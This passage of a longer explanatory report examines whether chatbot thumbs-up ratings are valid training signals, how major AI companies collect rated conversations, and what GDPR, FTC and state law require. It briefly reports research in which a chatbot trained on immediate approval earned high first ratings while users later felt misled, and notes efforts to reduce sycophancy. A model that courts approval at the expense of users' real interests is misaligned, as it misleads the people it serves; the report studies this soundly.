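The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. A developer can use approval as evidence without believing that it reveals values, as Nie and colleagues did when they gave users' signals a supporting role. The two sides still disagree about how much weight approval should get when users are badly placed to judge. A thumbs up for a travel plan is good evidence, especially after the trip. A thumbs up for the message to the sister is evidence that the draft expressed what the woman felt that evening. A chatbot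 that took it as a guide to how she wants to treat people could help her write a similar message to a colleague and lose that relationship too.

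## How can a developer test whether the data are good enough?

A thumbs up that reveals little about someone's values may still be useful for a less ambitious purpose. Developers can use in-app responses in four ways, and each claims more than the one before:

1. **Finding faults.** The developer concludes only that something went wrong in this conversation. One accurate complaint is enough, provided it has enough detail for someone to find the problem.
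2. **Comparing releases.** The developer concludes that one version serves users better than another. This requires random assignment, enough responses, and evidence that the new version didn't just change who responds.
3. **Training a reward model.** The developer relies on scores for answers that nobody has rated. The model has to predict responses it hasn't seen, and the scores have to stay accurate once another model has trained to raise them.
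4. **Inferring values.** The developer concludes that people would still approve after learning the facts and thinking about them, and knows why. This requires a comparison with people's considered judgments.

### Do complaints reveal the serious faults?

Complaints can be valuable even when they are rare. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, along with published and leaked evidence. At Facebook, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company predicted what people would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the X that dismisses a post, the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

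Counting complaints can still give a poor idea of which faults matter most. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues worked with eBay to study how products ask for feedback. They inspected 40 products with AI features, 32 of which had a feedback tool, and asked 24 eBay staff to evaluate some of the tools. They then built a prototype and watched 13 eBay customers use it to report imaginary problems.

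The customers readily used the thumbs for unhelpful answers. When the problem seemed harmful or technical, some ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it. They also disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. Many took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous and didn't think of harassment. A product could therefore collect thousands of complaints about unhelpful answers but very few about harmful ones.

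Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs with a visible label, six to eight optional reasons, a text box, and a separate link for reporting serious problems. The reasons should include offensive and harmful content even if people rarely choose them. This advice is sensible, but the study tested whether people could use the tool, not whether it helped eBay find more faults.

A developer could measure what share of serious faults users report by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations, with permission. If the reviewers find 50 serious faults and users complained about only 2 of them, users report about 4% of such faults. The developer can still fix what users report, but shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as a sign of safety.

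### Can a survey tell two releases apart?

The longest-running precedent for comparing releases is Google's Happiness Tracking Surveys, which Google began developing in 2006. Müller and Sedley describe them in *HaTS*. Each product invites a random group of its users every week and doesn't invite the same person again for 12 weeks, so at most about 8% of users get an invitation in any week. The survey asks how satisfied they are on a seven-point scale, then what frustrates them and what they like. Teams usually aim for 400 responses, which give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, or 1,000, which give about 3.

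The surveys have led to specific improvements. Users of one product were much less satisfied in one language than in others, and an investigation found many faults in that version. In a trial of another product's redesign, satisfaction was strongly correlated with how fast the product seemed, so the team reduced the product's delays before launching it. Google also surveys people randomly assigned to different versions of a product, which sometimes settles a comparison that usage logs leave unclear.

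However, Müller and Sedley acknowledged in 2014 that nobody had formally evaluated the surveys' validity or reliability. If a survey's scores change when the product changes, the survey measures something, but not necessarily what the developer wants to know. Google still uses the surveys. Maddock, Leitner and Wu write in *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) that a satisfaction score on its own is hard to interpret outside an experiment, since an average of 4 out of 5 gives engineers little idea of what to build.

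Scores for new AI features are harder to interpret because there are no earlier scores to compare them with. According to UXPA Magazine's *Aggregating Insights*, Google Workspace teams developing AI writing aids in 2019 relied on surveys for launch decisions but had no benchmarks. They created shared survey templates so that later teams could compare results.

A survey may also be too small to detect a real improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that most changes to how platforms rank posts have too little effect on overall satisfaction to measure reliably. If a new release raised the share of satisfied users from 50% to 50.5%, a developer would need about 157,000 responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 responses per version, a developer who found no significant difference would learn almost nothing about an effect that small.

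### Does predicting the response prove that it is worth training on?

Video platforms have trained models on satisfaction surveys for years. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube explained that it didn't want people to regret the time they spent watching, so it asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings other viewers would give, and YouTube tests its predictions against survey responses kept out of the training data.

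This test shows whether the model can predict star ratings, but not whether those ratings measure value. YouTube limits recommendations of videos such as those claiming that the Earth is flat, even though it acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with them.

Even predicting the survey response is difficult. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual responses. Weak predictions can still be useful on average. When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. This drop is better evidence than predictive accuracy, because Facebook measured misinformation separately from the survey.

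Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tried to validate its satisfaction question before training on the answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those questions, or at most about one response per 10,000 views. Viewers who said they were satisfied showed more positive behaviour than usual on the video, and those who said they were dissatisfied showed less. The team took this as evidence that the question was valid.

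Comparing the answers with behaviour can help detect random answers, but it can't show that the question is a better measure than behaviour. Kuaishou introduced the question because it considered clicks and watch time noisy and biased. If viewers watch and approve of videos they later regret, the survey and the behaviour will agree, and both will be misleading.

Kuaishou trained a new system on the responses and tested it for seven days in two parts of its service. The satisfaction measure rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while the dissatisfaction measure fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent. These were the results the team wanted, but the main evidence that users were more satisfied came from the same question used to train the system.

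Training can also weaken the connection between ratings and benefit. *RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot, decided whether to buy something, rated their satisfaction, and rated it again after receiving more information. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback got an average first rating of 3.74, but satisfaction then fell sharply, and the first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much people had benefited. With a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, the correlation was significant and satisfaction did not detectably fall. A developer who validates a rating before training therefore has to validate it again afterwards.

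### Preparing the question

A validation study is wasted if people misunderstand the question. Eckman and colleagues recommend first testing the wording in cognitive interviews, which show how people understand a question. They suggest following these with a small launch to check response rates, response times and how many people choose "don't know". The wording should suit a reader aged about 13 or 14, and any definitions should appear in the question itself, because people rarely open links.

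*To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley?* describes how researchers tested the smiley faces for Google's satisfaction scale. They asked users what each face meant to them and found meaningful differences between the candidate images. They also had people place each face on a scale from 0 to 100 so that designers could choose evenly spaced ones. This is a small test of construct validity, which is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture.

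Eckman and colleagues also suggest letting people say they don't know. In one labelling experiment, fewer than 3% chose this option, and offering it didn't change the overall distribution of labels. In another project, labellers marked themselves as uncertain more often on the kinds of text that were also difficult for the trained model. Eckman and colleagues favour asking a separate yes/no question about each quality, such as accuracy or tone, over giving people a list of boxes to tick, though yes/no questions can encourage people to say yes.

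Their other recommendations cover the collection itself:

- Randomise the order of items.
- Record how long people spend on each screen, and remind those who rush to take care.
- Include some items with known answers.
- Recruit a diverse group, and weight the results if it still doesn't match the population.
- Publish the instructions, the wording and information about who answered.

In a later talk, Eckman also recommends paying people adequately. Most of this advice is for paid labelers, and some of it is hard to apply to users, who write their own requests and expect to get on with their work. But a developer can follow nearly all of it in a study that people agree to join.

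### A validation study, step by step

The study below would test whether taps predict what people think after they have had time and information. Its numbers are made up but realistic for a large product.

1. **Prompt a random sample.** The product selects 20,000 sessions at random and asks for a thumbs up or down on one randomly chosen answer in each. Suppose 2,000 people respond. The developer also keeps a record of who ignored the question.
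2. **Ask some people again.** Three days later, 500 responders see the same request and answer and rate it again, without seeing their earlier rating. A different 500 do this after a month. Both groups also report whether they acted on the answer and whether they regret it. A further group gets the question for the first time after a month, which shows whether having rated an answer changes what people think of it later.
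3. **Interview a subsample.** An interviewer talks for an hour with each of 200 randomly chosen responders, and with 50 people who ignored the prompt. The interviewer doesn't know how they rated the answer. They discuss what the person wanted, what happened next, what an expert thinks of the answer's accuracy, and how a different answer might have helped. The person then gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much they would want this kind of help again. A second interviewer repeats 50 of the interviews.
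4. **Compare the results.** The developer decides in advance what would count as failure, then checks how well the original taps predict the interview scores and later regret.

Frik and colleagues paid $50 for an hour-long interview. At that rate, payments for 300 interviews would total $15,000, and staff time would probably cost more than that. This is expensive for a survey, but much less than the cost of training a large model on the wrong target.

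The developer should measure regret separately, because a tap can predict regret fairly well and still miss many of the answers people regret. Suppose 80% of ratings are thumbs up, and people later regret relying on 8% of those answers and 40% of the ones they rated thumbs down. Regret is five times as likely after a thumbs down, but 44% of the regretted answers got a thumbs up, and a model trained on the ratings would learn to produce more answers like those.

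The developer should also break the results down by topic. Taps might predict considered judgments very well for code and hardly at all for family quarrels. If only 10 people, 5% of those interviewed, are asked about relationships, their answers will have little effect on the overall result. The developer should therefore interview more people about the topics where approval is most likely to mislead.

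### What the correlation would mean

Suppose the taps and the interview scores have a correlation of 0.45. The correlation may be this low partly because neither measure is perfectly reliable. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error. A developer can estimate it from how closely repeated measurements agree, using the three-day repeats for taps and the repeated interviews for interview scores.

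Random errors in the two measures don't move together, so they add variation to each without adding any connection between them. This lowers the correlation by an amount that the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{tap}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{interview}}}$$

If the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, the square root of their product is about 0.57. That is the highest correlation to expect, even if taps and interviews measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.45 implies a true correlation of 0.45 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of about 0.27.

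If the true correlation is 0.80, taps measure roughly the right thing with a lot of noise, and more data will help. Averaging ten equally good taps about the same judgment would raise their reliability from 0.4 to 0.87, and their correlation with the interviews from 0.45 to about 0.66. If the true correlation is 0.27, the same averaging would raise the correlation with the interviews only from 0.15 to 0.22. Taps would then mostly be measuring something else, such as tone or relief at finishing a task, and the developer would need to ask a different question rather than collect more responses to the current one.

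With 200 interviews, the study could distinguish these cases. The 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.45 runs from 0.33 to 0.55, which implies a true correlation between 0.59 and 0.98. An observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation between 0.02 and 0.50. With only 13 interviews, as in the eBay study, the interval around 0.45 would run from −0.13 to 0.80. That is too wide to validate a measure, although 13 interviews can be enough to reveal a confusing button.

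A reliability of 0.4 is plausible for a single choice between two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If they chose each side equally often and never called a tie, 68% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 between the two sessions. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on comparisons where people had found one answer much better.

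That estimate comes from a small sample, and the correction is sensitive to it. If the taps' reliability were 0.6 instead of 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.45 would imply a true one of 0.65. If it were 0.2, the formula would give 1.1, which is impossible for a correlation, so one of the estimates would have to be wrong. Someone who changes their mind after three days may also have discovered that the answer was false, rather than made an error the first time. The developer should therefore estimate reliability from people who learned nothing new in the meantime.

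The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If a chatbot's charm influences both the tap and the interview, the correlation will be too high, and dividing by 0.57 will inflate it further. High reliability also doesn't show that a measure is valid. Someone who gives every goodbye a heart is consistent, but a developer can't learn from those hearts whether the chatbot helped.

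### How good a standard is the interview?

An hour-long interview can bring out reasons that a tap can't, but it isn't certain to reveal a person's true values. People may want to impress the interviewer, so a man who enjoyed a chatbot's flattery may claim he prefers honest criticism. The interviewer also decides which facts and alternatives to mention. If the person had no settled view beforehand, the interview may create the opinion it was supposed to measure.

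Waiting can improve people's judgment, but it can also make their answers less accurate. Müller and Sedley invite people to take Google's survey while they are using the product because memories fade and later experiences affect the answers. For example, a traveller may later blame a good itinerary for a trip that rain spoiled. For simple questions, such as whether an explanation was clear, an immediate tap in the app may be more accurate than an interview a month later.

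People who agree to an hour-long interview may also differ from those who refuse. Some interviewees never learn that a chatbot's answer misled them. The interviewer can tell them what an expert thinks, but those who trust the chatbot more than the expert may not be persuaded.

Outside experts can check the facts in an answer, but they can't easily replace the user on personal matters. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) tested whether people could judge answers on behalf of a particular kind of user. Pairs of people agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 40% of the time on a small set of prompts personalised for that user, partly because they had to apply preferences they might not share.

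The best check is to compare taps with several standards that have different weaknesses. For the woman who sent her sister a cutting message, these could include her own account, whether she later apologised, and whether she asked for similar help again. If taps predict all of these, the interviewer's influence is unlikely to explain the result, but the developer should be more cautious if taps predict only the interview scores.

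### Slower ways of asking about values

Developers can also learn about values directly from interviews, instead of using them to validate taps. They can also use public deliberation, in which a group of people, ideally chosen to reflect the population, study an issue, question experts and discuss it before giving their views.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-app response | Almost nothing per response | Potentially millions of users, but mostly those who choose to respond | One reaction to one answer |
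| Survey inside the product | Low, apart from reading the comments | A random sample of users, minus those who ignore it | A rating and perhaps a sentence or two of explanation |
| Long interview | About $50 per person, plus staff time | Usually dozens or hundreds of people | Reasons, consequences and changes of mind |
| Public deliberation | Many hours per person, plus experts and organisers | Usually dozens or hundreds, including people who don't use the product | Views formed after hearing the facts and other people's reasons |

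Written comments are a compromise between surveys and interviews. They reveal some of the reasons behind a rating, but a Google product can receive thousands in a month, more than its researchers have time to read. Maddock and colleagues now use a language model to sort the comments into categories that researchers describe in plain English. The model tends to be less accurate than a classifier trained for the purpose, and it may categorize the same comment differently from one run to the next. Researchers still need to label some comments by hand to measure how often the model is wrong.

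Deliberation costs far more. Paying 100 people $50 an hour for two eight-hour days would cost $80,000, before hiring experts or booking a room. It also has weaknesses, since the organisers choose the briefing materials and confident speakers can sway the rest. A group can't deliberate about every answer a chatbot gives, or find out whether a particular answer helped the person who received it.

But a group can discuss what a chatbot should do when someone asks for help with a cruel message, and it can include people who have received such messages. In-app feedback leaves those people out. Frik and colleagues place feedback tools near the bottom of the scales researchers use to rank public participation, because the company decides what to ask and users can only react. They recommend using such tools alongside methods that give people a part in decisions.

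A developer can use interviews or deliberation to decide what counts as good help, then check which in-app responses correlate with it. If people conclude that a good assistant should sometimes suggest waiting before sending an angry message, the developer can test whether users give that suggestion a thumbs down at the time but are grateful for it a week later. If so, the developer should keep the suggestion and stop treating an immediate thumbs down as evidence against it.

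## What are users told, and what does the law require?

When someone taps thumbs down in an ordinary chat, the company often receives the whole conversation, though the user may think they are only rating an answer. OpenAI and Google may then train on that conversation even if the user has opted out of training. People in a validation study, by contrast, agree beforehand to discuss their conversations.

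### What companies collect with a rating

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* (updated in November 2026), Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (undated) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (July 2026) describe these rules for consumer accounts:

| Company | What a rating can send | Can the company train on it after an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation | Yes |
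| Anthropic | The entire conversation | Probably |
| Google | The last 24 hours of chats, with any files in them | Yes |

Personal ChatGPT accounts share conversations for training by default, but users can turn this off. In an article updated in early December 2026, OpenAI told users that some of its staff and contractors may read their content to improve its models "unless you have opted out". The article doesn't mention feedback, so it is unclear whether they may read a conversation that an opted-out user has rated.

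OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (September 2026) gives no separate storage period for feedback. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already removed the identifying details and unlinked the chat from the account. A user who regrets rating a chat may therefore be too late to have it deleted.

Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the conversation, and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. It excludes material from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone has copied it into the chat. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens when a user who has declined training rates a conversation. But it describes feedback separately from that choice and makes no exception for users who declined, so it is safest to assume that a rating overrides the choice.

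Google's rule covers the most data. When a Gemini user turns off a setting called Keep Activity, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. If the user does, Google also collects context that includes the last 24 hours of chats and any content in them, such as uploads and data from connected apps. A user who gives a recipe a thumbs down could therefore also send Google that morning's conversation about a divorce. Trained reviewers look at the feedback, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Google also offers temporary chats, which it says it doesn't use for training.

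Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook's privacy policy now covers prompts, responses and feedback given to Meta's AI, as well as what other people tell the AI about a user. When people use Meta's AI to chat with a business, Meta tells them it may use their feedback and messages to improve its AI.

### Business accounts

By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from its business products. Organisations that use its programming interface can choose to share feedback. If they do, a member who taps thumbs down in the Playground, a website for trying out models, can send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, with any files.

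Anthropic also doesn't train on business conversations by default, but in the business version of its article on training, it says it may train on chats that people rate with the thumbs buttons. It keeps these chats for up to five years. A lawyer who rates an answer about a client's case could therefore give Anthropic the whole discussion. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can prevent this by turning off ratings for everyone in the organisation.

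Google gives some business users more protection than consumers. According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, no human reviews what Workspace and Education users write in Gemini Notebook, a research tool, even if they rate an answer. When conversation history is off in the Gemini app for Workspace, Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours, partly to process feedback.

### Do the buttons make this clear?

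The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer look like a way to rate that answer. The important information about how the feedback is used is in a form that opens after the tap, or in a help article that few users will read.

OpenAI says it tells users on one of its ChatGPT feedback forms that it may use the current chat to improve and train its models. This matches its policy on the two main points, that the whole chat is involved and that OpenAI may train on it. But people who have opted out of training could reasonably think their setting still applies, unless the form also mentions the exception for feedback. Anthropic has warned users on Claude's feedback form that submitting it sends the entire current conversation. This warning makes clear what Anthropic receives, but not that it may keep the conversation for five years.

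The mismatch is greater in comparison mode. Nothing in the question "Which response do you prefer?" suggests that the choice affects what OpenAI may do with the conversation. OpenAI gives thumbs as just one example of feedback, so its exception for opted-out users may cover these choices too. Google's 24-hour rule is even harder to guess, because the button is attached to a single answer but the rule can apply to other conversations.

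### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen instruction guides, internal messages and some of the users' prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT-generated answers. One aim is to make the model less sycophantic.

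The contractors don't see usernames, but above the prompt they sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked about before, which can include where the user may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation.

OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information from conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. If a filter fully cleaned 99% of 50,000 sensitive conversations, contractors could still read private details in the other 500. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about human readers, and pointed to a help page after the story came out. Anthropic confirmed that people also review conversations from its users who have allowed training.

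In the review process Cox describes, paid contractors judge new answers to users' messages, and users' own ratings play no part. It is unclear whether OpenAI also sends contractors conversations because a user tapped thumbs down. The reports do show that "improving the model" can mean a stranger reads the chat, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rate an answer.

Two users have since sued OpenAI in a proposed class action. They allege that it misled people about their privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

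### Legal grounds in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person, including ratings linked to an account. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it. In that case, an EU agency had given a consultancy comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes instead of names. As Constantin explains, the court also held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient can't identify them.

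A company also needs a legal ground for using the data. For model training, the main options are consent and legitimate interest. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask for consent, but it must have a lawful aim, show that the data are necessary for that aim, and weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses.

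Google relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for improving its models, and lists feedback among the information this covers. It relies on consent for a few features, such as recognising a user's voice. So in Google's legal account, a European who taps thumbs down isn't consenting to training. But the tap still allows Google to use chats it would otherwise have left out.

Under another rule, purpose limitation, companies must specify why they collect data and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose. If a company presented a button only as a way to report a fault, training on the conversation would be a new purpose. Whether that purpose was compatible with the original one would depend on how closely the two were related, what users expected and how sensitive the conversation was. Companies must also tell people who will receive their data and how long they will keep it.

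### Objecting and asking for deletion

People can withdraw consent or object to a use of their data based on legitimate interest. After an objection, the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. Either step can give the person a right to have the data erased.

Measures that protect privacy can make this right harder to use. Google keeps reviewed chats even after a user deletes their activity, because it has already disconnected those chats from the user's account. Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback. If a company no longer knows which conversations belong to a user, it may be unable to find them, and the GDPR doesn't generally require companies to collect more information just to identify someone. But a conversation whose text identifies a person is still personal data, even without a username.

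A user's objection to data use may not cover what other people reveal about them. Meta promises not to use an objector's conversations with its AI to develop future models, according to a copy of its objection form posted by anilkeshwani in *Object to your information being used for AI at Meta*. But Meta may still use information about the objector from other people's public posts.

### Opinion 28/2024 and the proposed changes

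The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that legitimate interest can justify AI training if the company passes the usual tests. One consideration is whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. The board added that meeting the duty to inform isn't enough by itself to create that expectation.

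This is a problem for companies that let a tap on a feedback button override an opt-out. The user has told the company not to train on their conversations, so they have good reason not to expect that it will. A clear notice beside the button would help the company's case much more than a sentence in a help article.

Under the opinion, a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can impose fines or order it to delete the data or, in some cases, the model.

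The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the company had tried to keep it out and removed what it found, or protected it where removal would take disproportionate effort. A third change would narrow the definition of personal data. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject that change.

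The existing rules continue to apply unless the European Parliament and the member states agree on a new text. An unconditional right to object would help users who opt out, since a company could no longer claim that its reasons outweighed theirs. It would not settle whether a later thumbs down cancels the objection.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

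A 2009 FTC case against Sears shows how deception law could apply to a rating button. Sears paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their online browsing. The software also recorded information such as shopping basket contents and online bank statements. The FTC alleged that it was deceptive to disclose this only deep in a long licence agreement. A company that presents a button as a rating, and explains only in a help article that pressing it sends the last day's chats, faces a similar objection. A notice on the form itself would be a much better defence.

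A 2022 FTC staff report on "dark patterns", designs that trick or steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, criticised hiding important information and pushing people to share more data than they intend. In 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow training on customers' data could be unfair or deceptive, especially if the new terms covered data the companies already had. Neither document is binding, but the FTC had already taken action over a similar change in 2004, after Gateway Learning revised its privacy policy to allow sharing customers' information and applied the revision to people who had signed up under the old policy.

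The FTC can also make a company delete models built from users' data. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed from users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about facial recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts.

Companies can argue that users agreed to the terms, as OpenAI did in August 2026 in a lawsuit over sharing information with third parties. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI said the plaintiff had consented to its terms and privacy policy, which told users that it might disclose their prompts. That suit isn't about ratings, but a company could raise a similar defence if an opted-out user sued over a thumbs down.

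### State law and children

California's privacy law requires companies to tell people what personal information they collect and why, and to limit its use to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. The law lets people stop a business from selling their information, but gives them no general right to stop it from training its own models on that information.

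Washington State has stricter rules for health information. Its My Health My Data Act generally requires a person's consent to collect their health information for any purpose other than providing a service they requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, nor does agreement obtained through deceptive design.

The federal law COPPA requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the child's age. Under rules that companies had to follow by April 2026, a service generally needs separate consent to disclose a child's data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC has said that disclosing data to train AI isn't integral.

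OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't for children under 13 and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can control whether OpenAI trains on the teenager's conversations. OpenAI's help articles don't explain whether the teenager can override that choice by rating an answer. COPPA doesn't settle the question, because it covers only children under 13.

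Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes a proposed class action, filed in October 2026, which alleges that OpenAI trained on data from millions of young users without valid consent. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of their claims resemble ones Meta had recently settled.

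### A friend's medical details

Suppose a man who has opted out of having his chats used for training asks ChatGPT how to support his friend Maria, who has just learned that she has multiple sclerosis. He mentions her name, her medication and the small company where she works, and says she hasn't told her boss. The advice is glib, so he taps thumbs down.

OpenAI's policy now allows it to train on the entire conversation. If the conversation were with Claude, Anthropic would store it for up to five years. If it were with Gemini and Keep Activity were off, Google would collect it and could also take others from the previous 24 hours. Removing the man's name from the record wouldn't protect Maria, and even if her name were removed too, a colleague who read about the medication and the workplace might recognise her.

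In Europe, the company would need a legal basis for using the man's data. If it relied on his consent, it would have to show that he understood what the tap did. If it relied on legitimate interest, his opt-out would count against it. A clear notice on the form could solve either problem in his case.

It couldn't solve the problem of Maria's data. The GDPR lets companies use health information only under certain exceptions, such as the explicit consent of the person it describes, and the man can't give that consent for her. None of the other exceptions fits a commercial chatbot's training data well, so the company's safest course is to remove her details before using the conversation. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 doesn't help much because it leaves out the rules on sensitive data. The man probably hasn't broken the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities, but that exemption doesn't cover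 the company.

Maria also has a right to know that a company holds information about her, but the company doesn't have to tell her directly if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. It would probably argue this about a first name in a chat. If she found out, she could ask the company to erase the information, but she would have to help it find the conversation. Deleting the stored chat wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from it.

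Maria would have less protection in most of the United States. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, but not a friend who talks to a consumer chatbot. California's right to deletion applies only to information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the information about Maria came from the man. Washington's law could help if Maria lives there, because its consent rule depends on whom the health information concerns, but it's unclear whether a court would apply it to a friend's remark to a chatbot. The FTC could act if the button had misled the man, but Maria never saw the button.

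The man can avoid most of this by not rating the answer, or by asking the question again in a new chat without identifying details and rating that answer instead. With Gemini, the new chat wouldn't help if he rated it within 24 hours of the first, because Google could still collect both. Companies could make these workarounds unnecessary by separating the rating from the conversation, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's session ratings. The man could then send a thumbs down in an ordinary chat without sending what he had written about Maria.

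## When does answering count as consent to shape an AI's values?

A company can sometimes lawfully train on a rating without the user's consent, so the fact that the training is lawful doesn't show that the user meaningfully agreed to it. One tap can also do several things at once.

Suppose a father asks a chatbot what to do about his 14-year-old son, who lied about where he spent the night. The chatbot recommends taking away the boy's phone for a month, and the father taps thumbs up. By answering, he may also have shared a conversation about his son, taken part in a test of a new, stricter version of the model, and helped make the model give stricter advice to other parents.

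### Four things a tap might agree to

The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind US research ethics, lists information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of consent. Research codes generally add the right to withdraw.

| What he might agree to | What he would need to understand | How he could refuse | Whether he could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | What the thumbs refer to | By ignoring the buttons | Yes, if the product lets him change the rating |
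| Sharing the conversation | What the company receives, who may read it and how long it keeps it | Usually only by not rating | Only while the company can still find the chat |
| Taking part in an experiment | That other users are getting a different version | Usually only by not using the product | Only by leaving |
| Shaping how the model treats other people | That his approval may change the advice other families get | Usually only by not rating | Not fully, once a model has trained on it |

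A deliberate tap is good evidence that the father agreed to answer. It is weaker evidence in comparison mode if the screen has no way to decline.

Consent to share a conversation for one purpose doesn't cover every later use. *RAW* (2026) used public collections of chats to study how people react when a chatbot refuses a request. The users had consented to public release, but the researchers acknowledge that those users hadn't specifically anticipated this kind of research. For that reason, the researchers published almost entirely aggregate results.

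The father's tap can't count as consent to the experiment, because the company assigned him to the stricter version before he tapped anything. Users who never rate an answer are in the experiment too.

Shaping the model is the hardest of the four to understand. If the father reads that feedback helps "improve our models", he might expect a faster or more accurate chatbot, not one that gives other families different advice.

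### What research codes require

Survey researchers often ask for consent at several stages. NORC, a US research organisation, treats participation as voluntary when it invites people to join its AmeriSpeak panel, when it sends them a survey, and at each question.

Professional codes set similar standards. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR)'s *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows people to refuse to take part, withdraw or skip any question, and gives them a right to honest information about how researchers will use data that identify them. The ICC/ESOMAR international code for market and social research (2025) defines consent much as the GDPR does and requires separate consent for non-research purposes.

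The Insights Association's *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026) is the code that bears most directly on AI. Researchers must get new consent before they use someone's data in a materially different way, and personal data "should not" go into AI training sets without informed consent. The association uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommended practice, so the rule on training is only a recommendation. It also generally doesn't count data as personal once researchers remove identifying details.

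These codes bind the associations' members. The Insights Association counts corporate research departments as researchers, but a product team isn't bound by the codes if its company hasn't joined.

### Why product tests usually fall outside

The Common Rule is the main set of US rules on human-subjects research. According to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, institutions must submit their studies to a review board and obtain informed consent, and can't spend federal money on human research that doesn't comply. A company that pays for its own tests therefore generally doesn't have to follow the rule.

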